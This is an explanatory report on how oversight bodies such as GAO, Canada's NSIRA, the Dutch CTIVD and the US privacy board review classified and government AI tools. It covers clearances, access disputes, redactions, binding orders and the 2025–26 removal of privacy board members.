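Reviewers can also apply the criticisms in the June report to their own use of AI. VA OIG found that the department did not centrally evaluate the prompts that clinical staff shared and had no way to label or trace text written by AI. An oversight body can avoid both problems by testing the prompts its staff use most and recording the tool, version and prompt with every AI summary in its files. It should also avoid using a vendor's product to analyse evidence about that product.

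AI can also fill some of the gaps in a team's skills. A statistician who rarely programs can ask a coding assistant to write the script that reruns a test. This could help a small office a great deal, as long as someone can tell whether the script is correct. Even a correct script can run on bad data, as it would have in the housing example with the 6,000 false zeros.

GAO's rules for its own AI require staff to review AI output before using it in an audit, base it on sources they can verify, and disclose the use of AI. Its AI Strategy adds that AI can't replace direct observation on site visits. GAO promises to hold itself to the standards it applies to the agencies it audits, but it doesn't yet meet all of them. It had criticised the IRS for inventory entries that didn't state an expected benefit, but in August 2026 it acknowledged that it still had to develop processes to track the costs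 and benefits of its own AI tools.

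## How do reviewers examine classified AI tools?

An intelligence agency may classify a model, its training data and its test results, and sometimes the fact that it uses the model. Reviewers need permission to see this material before they can rerun a test or search a log, and the government they are reviewing usually decides whether they get it.

### Getting a clearance

Countries differ in the details, but the American process is fairly typical:

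1. An employer sponsors the reviewer, since nobody can apply for a clearance independently.
2. The reviewer completes a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal convictions.
3. Investigators check the answers against official records and, for the higher levels, interview people who know the reviewer.
4. An official called an adjudicator weighs the results and grants or refuses the clearance.
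5. The reviewer signs a secrecy agreement, and the government keeps checking their records for as long as they hold the clearance.

The US has three classification levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on whether a leak could be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. An AI tool can move up a level without any change to its code. For example, a commercial translation program may be unclassified when an agency buys it and Top Secret once analysts load intercepted calls into it.

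The wait is long. According to ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026), defence contractors' employees waited 227 days for a Top Secret clearance in the first quarter of the 2026 fiscal year and 156 days for a Secret one, counting only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. The latest figures from ClearanceJobs are higher:

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 days | 21 days |
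| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

More than half of the wait comes after the investigation ends, so faster investigations alone would not solve the problem. Government employees may do somewhat better than contractors. The official *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, which covers the whole executive branch, describes total times as high but starting to improve. Older official figures are a poor basis for comparison because GAO found that much of the data reported to Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 underestimated how long the process took.

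These delays are hardest on oversight bodies that rely on temporary experts. Someone on a two-year secondment who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the first day would spend about a third of the secondment waiting for it. Permanent recruits wait too. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on the queue at the US cybersecurity agency, which was trying to rebuild its workforce after cuts the year before.

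### Why a clearance is not enough

A clearance only makes a person eligible to see classified information. Under the need-to-know rule, whoever controls a document must also decide that the person needs it for their task. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who works on Russian submarines has no right to browse files on Iranian banks.

Governments further restrict their most sensitive material by dividing it into compartments, each with its own list of authorised people. In the US, compartments protect intelligence sources and methods, and "special access programmes" do much the same for some military technology. Before a reviewer can get access to a compartment, a security officer explains its rules and has the reviewer sign another agreement. Some agencies also require a polygraph test.

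Reviewers then have to read the material on an approved computer in an approved room. They leave their phones and laptops outside, and their notes usually stay inside. These restrictions are tolerable for reading documents but awkward for testing a model. To rerun a test, a reviewer needs a computer on the classified network that is powerful enough to run the model, and statistical software that security staff have approved for that network. As with inspections at a vendor's office, an agency that owns the room and the computer can also watch the reviewer work.

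An oversight body can avoid some of this by building its own secure offices. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) moved into new high-security premises after a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, according to its *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Annual Report 2024* (2025).

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to choose which intercepted messages analysts should read first. The agency reports that the model sorted 9,400 of 10,000 test messages correctly, or 94 per cent. The messages come from two collection programmes in separate compartments, and a reviewer with a Top Secret clearance can see messages from only one programme. That programme supplied 7,000 of the messages, and the reviewer finds that the model sorted 6,790 of them correctly, or 97 per cent. By subtraction, the model sorted 2,610 of the other 3,000 correctly, or 87 per cent.

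The error rate is therefore more than four times as high on the messages the reviewer can't read. The model may handle the language of those messages badly, the answers used to score it may be wrong, or the agency may have miscounted the total. If the official in charge of the second compartment decides that the reviewer has no need to know, the reviewer can't find out which explanation is right.

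### When the reviewed government controls access

A government can limit a review by refusing a reviewer a security clearance, by keeping reviewers out of a classified compartment, or by deciding how much of their report the public may read. In Canada, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service carries out security assessments that other departments use when they grant clearances, and it is also one of the main agencies that the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency reviews. American courts offer little help to someone refused a clearance, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to one and that the decision belongs to the executive branch.

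An agency doesn't have to abuse these powers to benefit from them. A slow decision about one compartment can outlast a review, and reviewers who will need the agency's cooperation again next year may soften their criticism. Countries have tried several remedies:

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Access by right of office | The government can't refuse a clearance to a judge or member of parliament who doesn't need one | Their staff still need clearances, and few judges can examine a model |
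| Vetting by a separate authority | The reviewed agency can't keep out a reviewer it dislikes | The agency still controls its compartments |
| A law that overrides need to know | Reviewers decide which records are relevant | Vetting takes as long as before, and officials still have to find the records |
| A classified report with a public version | Ministers get the full findings and the public gets some of them | The government influences what the public version omits |

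Members of the US Congress and federal judges have access to classified information because of the office they hold, but the executive branch briefs only a handful of congressional leaders on some covert operations. Members of Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP), by contrast, must obtain security clearances.

Canada also has an intelligence commissioner, a retired judge who approves or rejects certain activities of CSIS and the country's cyberspy agency before they begin. The commissioner issued a record 14 decisions in 2025, according to rdnewsNOW's *Federal intelligence commissioner issued record number of decisions last year* (2026). One person can carefully study 14 requests a year but could not keep up with dozens of AI models that change every few weeks.

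The UK has a partly separate vetting system, in which a unit of the Cabinet Office vets most officials who need a clearance. The unit is still part of the government, but it has less reason than an intelligence agency to fear a particular reviewer.

A law that overrides the need-to-know requirement probably matters most for continuing oversight. Reviewers need a clearance decision only occasionally, but they may need access to another compartment every time an agency adds a data source to a model.

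### Canada's review of AI in national security

NSIRA has such a law, and the Federal Court's *Attorney General of Canada v. Osama El-Bahnasawy* (2025) sets out its main provisions. "Despite any other Act of Parliament", NSIRA is entitled to timely access to any information that a department possesses or controls. For its reviews, this expressly includes lawyers' advice. Officials must provide the documents and explanations that NSIRA considers necessary, and NSIRA decides whether a record is relevant. An official in charge of a compartment therefore can't lawfully refuse reviewers access on the grounds that they have no need to know.

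NSIRA began a review of AI under this law on 27 October 2025. Its chair, Marie Deschamps, announced the review in a letter to ministers, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025). The reviewers would examine how departments define, use and govern AI in their national security and intelligence work. They might request documents, access to systems, written explanations, briefings, interviews and surveys, and might independently inspect some technical systems. Those inspections could matter a great deal, because reviewers who only receive briefings have to trust each department's description of its own tools.

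Deschamps addressed the letter to the prime minister and 12 other ministers and copied it to 22 senior officials. The recipients included the heads of CSIS, the federal police (RCMP) and the cyberspy agency, but also those of the tax agency, the food inspection agency and the nuclear safety regulator. Casting the net this widely makes sense because security work uses AI in many places. CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026) describes some examples:

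- CSIS planned a pilot of tools that transcribe audio, translate material and examine documents, and a test of a chatbot for writing and summarising.
- The RCMP had used face matching to sort large collections of images and video from investigations.
- The cyberspy agency uses machine learning to detect and classify malicious software.
- The passport programme uses facial recognition to detect fraud.
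- Transport Canada was developing a tool that helps assess threats to passenger aircraft.

According to the letter, the review aims to set a baseline that will guide later reviews and point to gaps and risks. This aim is modest but useful. The Dutch committee CTIVD, which can search the systems of the country's intelligence services directly, found that even the services lacked an overview of their AI. A Canadian baseline would let NSIRA see in a few years which tools were new and whether departments had fixed the gaps. It would not establish that any tool works unless the technical inspections include tests.

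NSIRA's right of access excludes only Cabinet confidences, which are records of ministers' collective deliberations and the papers prepared for them. Reviewers could therefore examine a surveillance model in detail without learning what ministers heard about its risks before they approved it. In June 2024 a minister told parliamentarians that Parliament had protected these records when it created NSIRA and NSICOP, and that the prime minister had exceptionally authorised the disclosure of some (openparliament.ca, 2024).

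Departments also resist giving reviewers access that the law grants. The 2025 court case began with a complaint about the RCMP's part in an American terrorism investigation. In January 2022 NSIRA asked for the legal advice the RCMP had received, and in April the government's lawyers refused. NSIRA issued a summons in 2024, the attorney general challenged it, and the Federal Court upheld the summons in June 2025, almost three and a half years after the request. The dispute was over the wording of the law's section on complaints. The section on reviews explicitly mentions legal advice, so NSIRA's AI reviewers have a stronger position. The Robodebt case showed that advice from a department's own lawyers can be the most important document in a file.

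NSIRA reported that some departments had become faster and more thorough in 2024, but that inconsistent answers to its requests were still routine and some institutions still resisted its access rights. Outdated departmental computer systems also sometimes slowed its work. NSIRA raises these problems with senior officials and, if necessary, ministers, "with mixed results".

Staffing may limit NSIRA's AI review more than its legal powers do. NSIRA's *Departmental Plan* for 2026–27 provides for 85 full-time staff, 54 of them for reviews and complaints. NSIRA expects spending cuts to remove about 12 posts by 2028–29, and acknowledges that the technical side of intelligence work is growing quickly. In 2024–25, staff took an average of 16 months to complete their work on a review, against a target of 12. At that pace, the AI review would finish around the end of February 2027.

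When NSIRA last updated its page on the review, in December 2025, it listed the work as in progress and had published only the letter. It has since released findings on related subjects. *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities* (Bronskill, 2026) reported in November that NSIRA thought the military had legal authority to gather publicly available information online, but that the military's policy did not adequately address the privacy risks. The concern applies to AI too, because software that combines thousands of public posts can reveal things about a person that no single post does.

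### Public versions of secret reports

No minister or official has editorial control over NSIRA's findings, but the government influences which passages the public can read, because NSIRA must consult departments about information that could harm national security. When NSIRA issued its annual report, it had published five of its nine reports from 2024, and the other four were being redacted or awaiting redaction. NSIRA complained that departments demanded excessive or unsupported redactions whenever it consulted them about a public request for records.

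Some of these disputes reach the courts. In the Federal Court's *Attorney General of Canada v. Gareth Llewellyn* (2024), the attorney general asked a judge to confirm redactions in documents that NSIRA had produced. A judge who can read both the redacted and unredacted versions is probably the fairest person to settle such a dispute, but this case took about 15 months, from the application in October 2022 to the order in January 2024.

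Delay can make a public report much less useful. In *Watchdog finds problems with spy service's use of legal authority*, Bronskill (2026) described an NSIRA report, released in September 2026, on CSIS operations in 2022 and 2023. An AI tool from 2022 would probably have gone through several versions by then, or disappeared. The parliamentary committee, NSICOP, was quicker with a report on access to communications. It gave the classified version to the prime minister in March 2025, and a revised version reached Parliament that September.

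New Zealand has completed a classified review of AI use by its security service and its signals intelligence agency, and published a summary, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026). Brendan Horsley, the inspector-general who oversees both agencies, found that they had approached AI cautiously. Neither had let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. They used it for tasks such as sorting large amounts of data for people to analyse.

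Horsley also found that guidance on AI was spread across the agencies' document systems and that some documents did not describe risks well enough. He recommended an authoritative, current source of information for each tool. The agencies had set up a group of technical, legal and other specialists whose tasks include compiling a central record of the systems in use.

The summary is three pages long and leaves out technical capabilities and operations, as the inspector-general's legal duties require. Readers learn what Horsley concluded but can't judge whether the evidence supports it. For example, the summary doesn't give the number of tools or explain how Horsley established that no one relied on an output for a decision. An analyst who reads only the documents a model ranks highest is in a sense relying on the model, even if a person makes every later decision.

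Without exposing how a tool works, a public version could also give the number of tools, how many the reviewers tested, how many of their requests the agency refused, and how many findings the summary omits. NSIRA already does something similar in its annual report, which gives the total number of findings (67) and recommendations (45) in the year's reviews, including those not yet public. It also announces on social media when it has sent a report to a minister, so that journalists know there is a report to request.

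### What American reviewers can't see

GAO has staff with high-level clearances, but a 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence limits what they can review. It tells intelligence agencies to cooperate with GAO but generally to withhold information for audits of core intelligence work, defined as collection operations, analysis and analytical techniques, counterintelligence operations and funding. A model that ranks intercepted messages is almost certainly an analytical technique, so GAO might be able to review how an agency hires data scientists, but not whether their model works. GAO also can't sue for intelligence records that the president has designated (see the earlier section on access).

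The executive branch justifies the restriction by noting that the intelligence committees of Congress already oversee this work. The committees have cleared staff and considerable power over budgets. But the restriction keeps GAO's programmers and statisticians away from tools that almost nobody else outside the agencies can test. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the committee sent to the full Senate in May, would have the Director of National Intelligence review AI that supports targeting. The head of the intelligence community would then be reviewing the community's own tools.

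The public inventories don't help either, because they leave out AI in national security systems. US law defines these broadly as systems that are used for intelligence, codebreaking, military command or weapons, are critical to military or intelligence missions, or hold classified information. Routine systems such as payroll don't count as critical to a mission. Just Security proposed in 2024 that each agency head name a senior official to notify an outside oversight body of every existing or planned national security AI system. That would give cleared reviewers an inventory without publishing it.

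In October 2024 President Biden issued NSM-25, a memorandum on AI in national security. Its accompanying framework banned some uses, identified high-impact ones that needed more scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Reviewers could use the framework as a partial standard for judging classified tools, much as GAO uses its own framework for unclassified ones.

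Neither document is still in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and argued that it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

The new memorandum requires AI to be reliable and controllable and prohibits unlawful surveillance, but it doesn't list banned or high-impact uses. EPIC criticised it for giving agencies little guidance on protecting people's rights. A separate policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex were due by 3 September 2026. Under the memorandum, the policy should be as consistent as is appropriate with OMB's rules for other agencies, so it could restore some of the lost safeguards. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for following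 the rules and gives no role to GAO, inspectors general or the US privacy board.

### The EU's exemption and its non-public register

The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who uses them. The Act doesn't apply to a face-matching tool that an intelligence service uses only to look for foreign spies, but it does apply if the police borrow the tool, even temporarily, to identify a burglar. Oversight bodies may therefore need to know who else uses an exempt tool, which an intelligence service may not want to tell them. Oversight of the exempt uses depends on national law.

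Law enforcement tools fall under the Act, but many will not appear in its public database. Once the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply, developers and users of these systems in policing, migration, asylum and border control will register them in a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read.

The secure section of the register will contain less detail than the public section, even though only officials can read it. The public section requires a developer to describe briefly what data a system uses and how it works, but the secure section does not. In the secure section, a police force also does not have to summarize its assessment of the tool's effects on fundamental rights. An authority will be able to learn from the register that a tool exists and who is responsible for it, and can then use its other powers to get the documents.

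### Sources and methods

The small number of reviewers gives little support to agencies' argument that every additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. If 3,000 employees can already see a tool's results, five reviewers increase the number of people with access by less than 0.2 per cent.

Reviewers often see more than an ordinary employee. An agency may divide its secrets among four compartments so that no analyst knows more than a quarter of them. A reviewer with access to all four would be an unusually valuable target for a foreign spy. AI adds to the danger because a person who knows a model's inputs and thresholds may work out how to evade it, and some models can reveal parts of their training data. These are good reasons to keep review teams small, use secure rooms and give only one or two members access to everything.

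Foreign partners may also object. Intelligence services usually share information on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without permission. An ally that expects reviewers to read its material might share less, and outsiders can't check how often this happens. The worry is weaker among countries with similar reviewers. Canada's closest intelligence partners (the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand) all have them, and NSIRA exchanges methods with those reviewers through a joint council.

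Secrecy keeps people from using most of the methods that reveal mistakes in other government tools to check classified ones. Rotterdam's welfare model came under scrutiny partly because journalists could request its code. A person who receives notice that AI contributed to a decision can challenge that decision. Just Security points out that such notice is the exception in national security cases, and that governments also use secrecy to block lawsuits.

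NSIRA accepts that complete transparency could help adversaries. As with trade secrets, this risk is a stronger reason to withhold a model's threshold from the public than from a cleared reviewer with a legal mandate. The reviewer's access is especially important when no journalist, court or affected person could find an error.

### What experts without clearances can do

Much of test design doesn't require secret data. An expert without a clearance can decide which kinds of error matter, calculate how many cases a test needs and write the software that counts the errors. A cleared reviewer can then run that software inside the secure room.

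Suppose an intelligence agency wants to use a commercial program to transcribe intercepted phone calls. A speech specialist without a security clearance tests the program on public recordings in the same languages and finds that it gets 8% of words wrong. A cleared reviewer runs the same test on intercepted calls and finds an error rate of 23%. The specialist suspects that poor sound quality is the cause, so she reduces the public recordings to telephone quality and repeats the test. The error rate rises to 20%. Sound quality therefore probably explains most of the difference, and the specialist can recommend a program designed for telephone speech without hearing an intercepted call.

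Reviewers can examine the public version of a program in place of the classified one only if the agency hasn't since trained its copy on its own recordings, because that training would make the public version a poor guide to the one in use.

When no suitable public data exists, experts can create synthetic data, which is artificial data that resembles real records, such as made-up travel histories for a tool that looks for suspicious journeys. Agencies can also use it early on. Horsley explains that New Zealand law lets an agency try out a tool on dummy data without authorisation, but still requires a warrant for covert surveillance that uses AI. Synthetic data can help reviewers check whether a tool crashes, mishandles missing dates or treats two otherwise identical travellers differently. But they can't use it to measure how often the tool is wrong about real people, because the people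 who created the data had to guess what real records look like.

Outside experts can also criticise an agency's methods if the agency publishes them. NSPM-11 required officials to submit standard methods for testing national security AI by 3 October 2026, for review before publication "where appropriate". Even a partial version would let statisticians see whether agencies check small groups separately. The memorandum also told officials to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government, which it describes as support for federal work on AI and national security. An oversight body that wanted to use those experts might therefore have to ask the government it was reviewing.

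Even a simple test result can be secret. A target who learned that a tool had an error rate of 23 per cent for one language might use that language on the phone. Before the test begins, cleared reviewers and outside experts should therefore agree with the agency on which numbers may be released. If they wait until the results are in, the agency will know which numbers are embarrassing and could try to keep them secret.

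## What gives reviewers' findings force, and what weakens it?

Most oversight bodies can't make an agency fix a tool or stop using it. They can recommend a change. The law may then require the agency to reply, and legislators may ask questions or withhold money. A few bodies can issue binding orders.

| What follows a finding | Who has to act | What the agency risks by doing nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
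| Recommendation | The agency, if it agrees | The recommendation stays open on a public list | GAO, inspectors general |
| Duty to reply | The head of the agency | Questions about a missing or evasive reply | US agencies must write to Congress within 180 days of a GAO recommendation |
| Report to parliament | Legislators | Hearings, bad publicity or a new law | CTIVD's public reports |
| Budget consequence | Legislators | Less money, or money with conditions | Congress can bar spending on a particular tool |
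| Binding order | The agency, unless it wins an appeal | Breaking the law | CTIVD's power over some datasets |

A single finding can lead to several of these. Suppose GAO recommends that an agency test a fraud model on small groups of claimants. The agency's head agrees in a letter to Congress but gives no date. A year later, a committee that controls spending asks for the results, learns that there are none, and makes GAO's recommendation binding by adding a line to the budget that bars the agency from using the model until it has run the test. This works when legislators take an interest, which is more likely with a tool that affects thousands of voters than with one that sorts intercepted messages.

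A binding order doesn't depend on a sympathetic committee, but it usually covers less than a recommendation can. An oversight body can order an agency to delete data it holds unlawfully. It is much harder to order an agency to keep better records or hire a good statistician, and those may be the changes a tool most needs.

### How follow-up works

GAO keeps a public list of its recommendations. Its staff ask agencies for evidence of action and mark a recommendation as implemented when the evidence satisfies them. They can also close a recommendation that an agency refuses to carry out or that no longer applies. Because some changes take years, GAO measures the share implemented after four years. In recent years, that share has been roughly three-quarters across all subjects.

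In December 2023, after reviewing AI across the government, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. The four-year results for that year's recommendations are not due until fiscal year 2028, which is a long wait in a field that changes as quickly as AI. OMB has since replaced its main rules on AI, so GAO may have to close some recommendations because the rules behind them no longer exist. That would reduce the number of open recommendations without improving any AI tool.

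An implementation rate also weights every recommendation equally. An agency that carries out 15 of 20 recommendations scores 75 per cent, whether the other five concern a face-matching tool that misidentifies people or missing dates in an inventory. Recommendations to produce a document are probably the easiest to close. If GAO recommends a monitoring plan and the agency writes one, GAO can mark the recommendation implemented, even if nobody is following the plan a year later.

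An agency's agreement is even weaker evidence. Five British police forces fully or partly accepted all 107 of the data protection regulator's recommendations, but they may since have carried out most of them or very few.

### A threatened order in the Netherlands

CTIVD, the Dutch review committee, has binding power over extensions that let the intelligence services keep bulk datasets collected through hacking and other special powers for more than 18 months. To get an extension, a service must explain to the minister why it still needs the data, why the intrusion is proportionate and why a less intrusive method wouldn't be enough.

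CTIVD's report 84 describes the one case in which it saw reason to use this power. CTIVD told the service, which withdrew its request and did not keep the data beyond the original period, so CTIVD did not need to issue an order.

CTIVD believes the case shows that its binding power is essential to prevent unlawful use of data. The events support this, because the service gave up data it had wanted to keep once it knew an order was likely. But it might have done the same after a firm recommendation. CTIVD did not identify the dataset or say how many extensions it had accepted, and one withdrawal among five requests would mean something different from one among a hundred. The committee also has an interest in the conclusion, since the act that gives it this power is temporary and the government is revising the main intelligence law.

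For comparison, the same report covers bulk datasets that the services buy, find in public sources, or receive from informants and foreign partners. CTIVD has no binding power over these. The head of the service must review them every 12, 24 or 36 months, depending on their sensitivity. CTIVD checked a sample and found several that the service had reviewed late or not at all. It called this unlawful, but could only recommend that the services find and review the other overdue datasets.

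CTIVD also found that these datasets contain sensitive data more often than the ones over which it has binding power. It recommended that the law set safeguards according to how far the use of a dataset intrudes on people's rights, regardless of how the service obtained it. That seems clearly right. The deadlines and decision-makers also differ between the two groups of datasets, so the comparison does not prove that binding power would have prevented the late reviews. The reviews without binding power still had some value, since CTIVD could follow the reasoning in every one it sampled and some had led the services to destroy data.

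A committee with binding power can end up reviewing decisions it helped make. Suppose CTIVD lets an extension stand in March, and in October its reviewers find that the service has used the dataset to train a model nobody had mentioned. To criticise the extension, they would have to admit that their own committee had missed something. The services may also begin to treat the committee's silence as approval and tell critics that CTIVD saw no problem.

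An oversight body can limit this danger by having different staff handle the extensions and the later investigations. It can also publish how many requests it examined, how many it objected to and how many were then withdrawn. When CTIVD issues an order, the minister's right to appeal helps because a court can consider whether CTIVD was right. But when a service withdraws its request, no court considers the question, and nobody outside learns where the legal limit lies.

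### The US privacy board

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has no binding power. Congress created it on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission and gave it its present form in 2007. It is meant to ensure that the government balances counterterrorism with privacy and civil liberties. The president appoints its five members for six-year terms, with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board needs three members for a quorum.

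According to Just Security, the board can review any counterterrorism programme except covert operations. It can see classified documents and question officials, and if an agency withholds something, the board can complain to the agency's head. It can also have the attorney general subpoena people outside government. The board can recommend that an agency end a programme, but its influence comes mainly from telling Congress and the public things they couldn't otherwise know. Its reports on the bulk collection of Americans' call records and on warrantless surveillance contributed a great deal to debates about reform.

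Before 2025, critics also thought the board's report on surveillance under an executive order was weak, and one of its own members criticised the board for not seeking to declassify a report on XKeyscore, a National Security Agency (NSA) system. The board was also very small. Its 2023 budget of $12.3 million equalled about $7 for every $100,000 of the estimated $175 billion that the US spent on counterterrorism in 2018.

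### The removals and the court case

On 21 January 2025, a White House personnel official emailed members of the board asking them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Those who did not resign were notified that they had lost their jobs. The president removed all three Democrats, Travis LeBlanc, Edward Felten and Sharon Bradford Franklin. This left the board with one member, the Republican Beth Williams, and without a quorum. LeBlanc and Felten sued, but Franklin did not join them, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

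Congress had not expressly limited the president's power to remove the board's members, so the judges had to decide whether the board's purpose implied a limit. Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that it did. Without a limit, he wrote, members would be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ordered that LeBlanc remained a member, with a term until January 2028. Felten's term had already ended, but he could stay for up to a year, until January 2026.

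The government appealed, and on 1 July three appeals judges suspended Walton's order. In the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), they reasoned that a law must use very clear language to restrict the president's removal power, and that the board's statute contained no such language. Courts had sometimes inferred protection from removal for officials who judge cases, but the board only analyses what the executive branch does and gives advice. LeBlanc and Felten argued that the board could not do its job without a quorum. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about other agencies and still refused to let dismissed members return while their cases continued.

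In August the Justice Department also argued that it was "particularly implausible" that Congress had created a removal restriction when it rewrote the board's statute in 2007, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). In October the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided whether the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported.

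In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). Congress had relied on that precedent when it set up many independent agencies. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power, so the president must control it. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) listed the agencies that handle job discrimination, federal employees' appeals and product safety among those whose independence is now in doubt.

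The privacy board's former members could still argue that their case is different, because a body that only gives advice exercises little executive power. But they would also have to overcome the fact that the statute doesn't limit removal. Even a complete victory would no longer restore the quorum, because Felten's extra year has passed. Only LeBlanc could return, and he and Williams would make two members. The board needs new appointments, and the president decides whether to nominate anyone.

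The two rulings also make it harder to strengthen American oversight bodies. If Congress gave the privacy board the power to stop a programme, which CTIVD has in some cases, the board would exercise more executive power and so have an even weaker claim to independence from the president.

### Reports from a board of one

In October 2024, while it still had a quorum, the board adopted a policy that allows its staff to publish reports when it lacks one. Williams told a conference in February 2025 that the board was "open for business". She pointed out that it had lacked a quorum several times before, most recently in 2021 and 2022, when staff produced recommendations on the CIA.

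PCLOB's staff published *Use of Open Source Information by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* in November 2025, almost nine years after a full board approved the project in January 2017. The report covers the public and commercial data that the FBI uses in counterterrorism, and the tools that search it. Staff read the FBI's policies, sent it several rounds of questions and watched demonstrations of the tools.

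The board's staff found that the FBI had privacy safeguards at every stage and did not buy continuous location data from phone companies. At the board's request, the FBI also released large parts of its internal policies for the first time. But it did not let the staff publish details about three tools that can collect more sensitive data: Clearview AI, which matches faces, and Babel Street and ZeroFox, which search online material. The White House, the FBI and Congress received a fuller version of the report.

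The public can therefore learn that the FBI has extra safeguards for Clearview AI, but not what those safeguards are, how often agents use the tool or how often it picks the wrong person. An appendix is supposed to explain how the FBI "has successfully used" the three tools, but its example is invented. Swift and Dinzeo (2025), in *AI tools central to FBI counterterrorism efforts, US privacy board says*, reported that digital rights groups saw significant privacy concerns in the FBI's access to data brokers.

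The staff also could not evaluate whether the FBI's newer policies worked in practice. The FBI told them that it does not monitor every search its employees make with these tools, because vendors would then have to store the searches permanently, which would threaten privacy. Supervisors instead review case files, typically every 30 or 90 days, but they won't see a search that an employee made for private reasons and left out of the file. The FBI's privacy concern is reasonable, but the FBI could presumably keep a log of the searches on its own systems.

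The next major report concerned Section 702, a law that lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. The data also includes Americans' communications with those foreigners, and the FBI can search it for Americans by name. PCLOB's staff published the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) on 2 April 2026, shortly before the law was due to expire. They concluded that the programme was among the country's most valuable intelligence tools and that reforms Congress made in 2024 appeared to be working.

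Their figures mostly support the second conclusion. The FBI made 57,094 searches for Americans in 2023 and 7,413 in 2025, a fall of 87 per cent. Between April and November 2024, 98.5 per cent of these searches followed the rules. The Justice Department now audits every such search, but nobody audits every use of the FBI's commercial tools. But the number of searches rose by about a third in 2025, from 5,518 in 2024. Searches on sensitive subjects, such as politicians, journalists and religious groups, rose from 227 to 839.

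Evidence of the Section 702 programme's value is harder to interpret. In 2025, 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing contained NSA information from the programme. This shows that analysts use the information widely, but it doesn't show how much they would have missed without it.

### Was the Section 702 report independent?

The staff warned that the FBI might now be making too few searches. Officials had told them that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment could discourage employees from making searches they should make. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* observed that this emphasis was unusual for a body that had historically concentrated on misuse.

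Critics rejected the whole report. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union told Nextgov that it was the product of a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns and that nobody should take it seriously. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report". Senator Ron Wyden objected that the only remaining member, Beth Williams, was a former Trump appointee. Williams had served in the Justice Department in Trump's first term. She had also published an article urging Congress to renew the law, which made it easy to see her as an advocate.

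A spokesperson for the board replied that its professional staff had written the report under rules that a full board had adopted. *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, praised the report's detail and said it should reassure legislators who doubted that the administration was carrying out the 2024 reforms in good faith. The post also claimed that the FBI's searches had "continued to drop dramatically", but they rose in 2025.

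The critics are right that the 2026 report is not the kind Congress intended. When the board has members from both parties, readers can see where they agree and read the objections where they don't. In 2023 the board split three to two over whether a court should approve the FBI's searches for information about Americans, with Williams in the minority. The 2026 report has no dissent because the board had no other member who could write one.

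That is not a good reason to ignore its facts. The surveillance court and the Justice Department's inspector general, neither of which answers to Williams, had both concluded in 2025 that the FBI was following the search rules better. The staff's concern about too few searches has much less support. It rests largely on explanations from the government, which wants to keep the power, so a reader could accept the compliance figures and still reject the concern.

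More recent evidence would help, but a newer ruling by the surveillance court was still secret in late November 2026, 72 days after its release was due. The privacy group EPIC had sued to obtain it (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*).

The report did not settle the argument in Congress either. In June, the Washington Examiner's *Republicans race to confirm Trump DNI pick Jay Clayton* (2026) described a temporary lapse in the government's surveillance powers. Congress was still considering whether to renew the law in November, although Rijo reported that officials could compel companies to help until March 2027.

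### The board in late 2026

Williams was apparently still the only member in autumn 2026. PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists her statement on the 25th anniversary of the 2001 attacks, and a July meeting with a European commissioner about the board's role in protecting data that moves between the EU and the US. The board's condition therefore matters to Europeans too.

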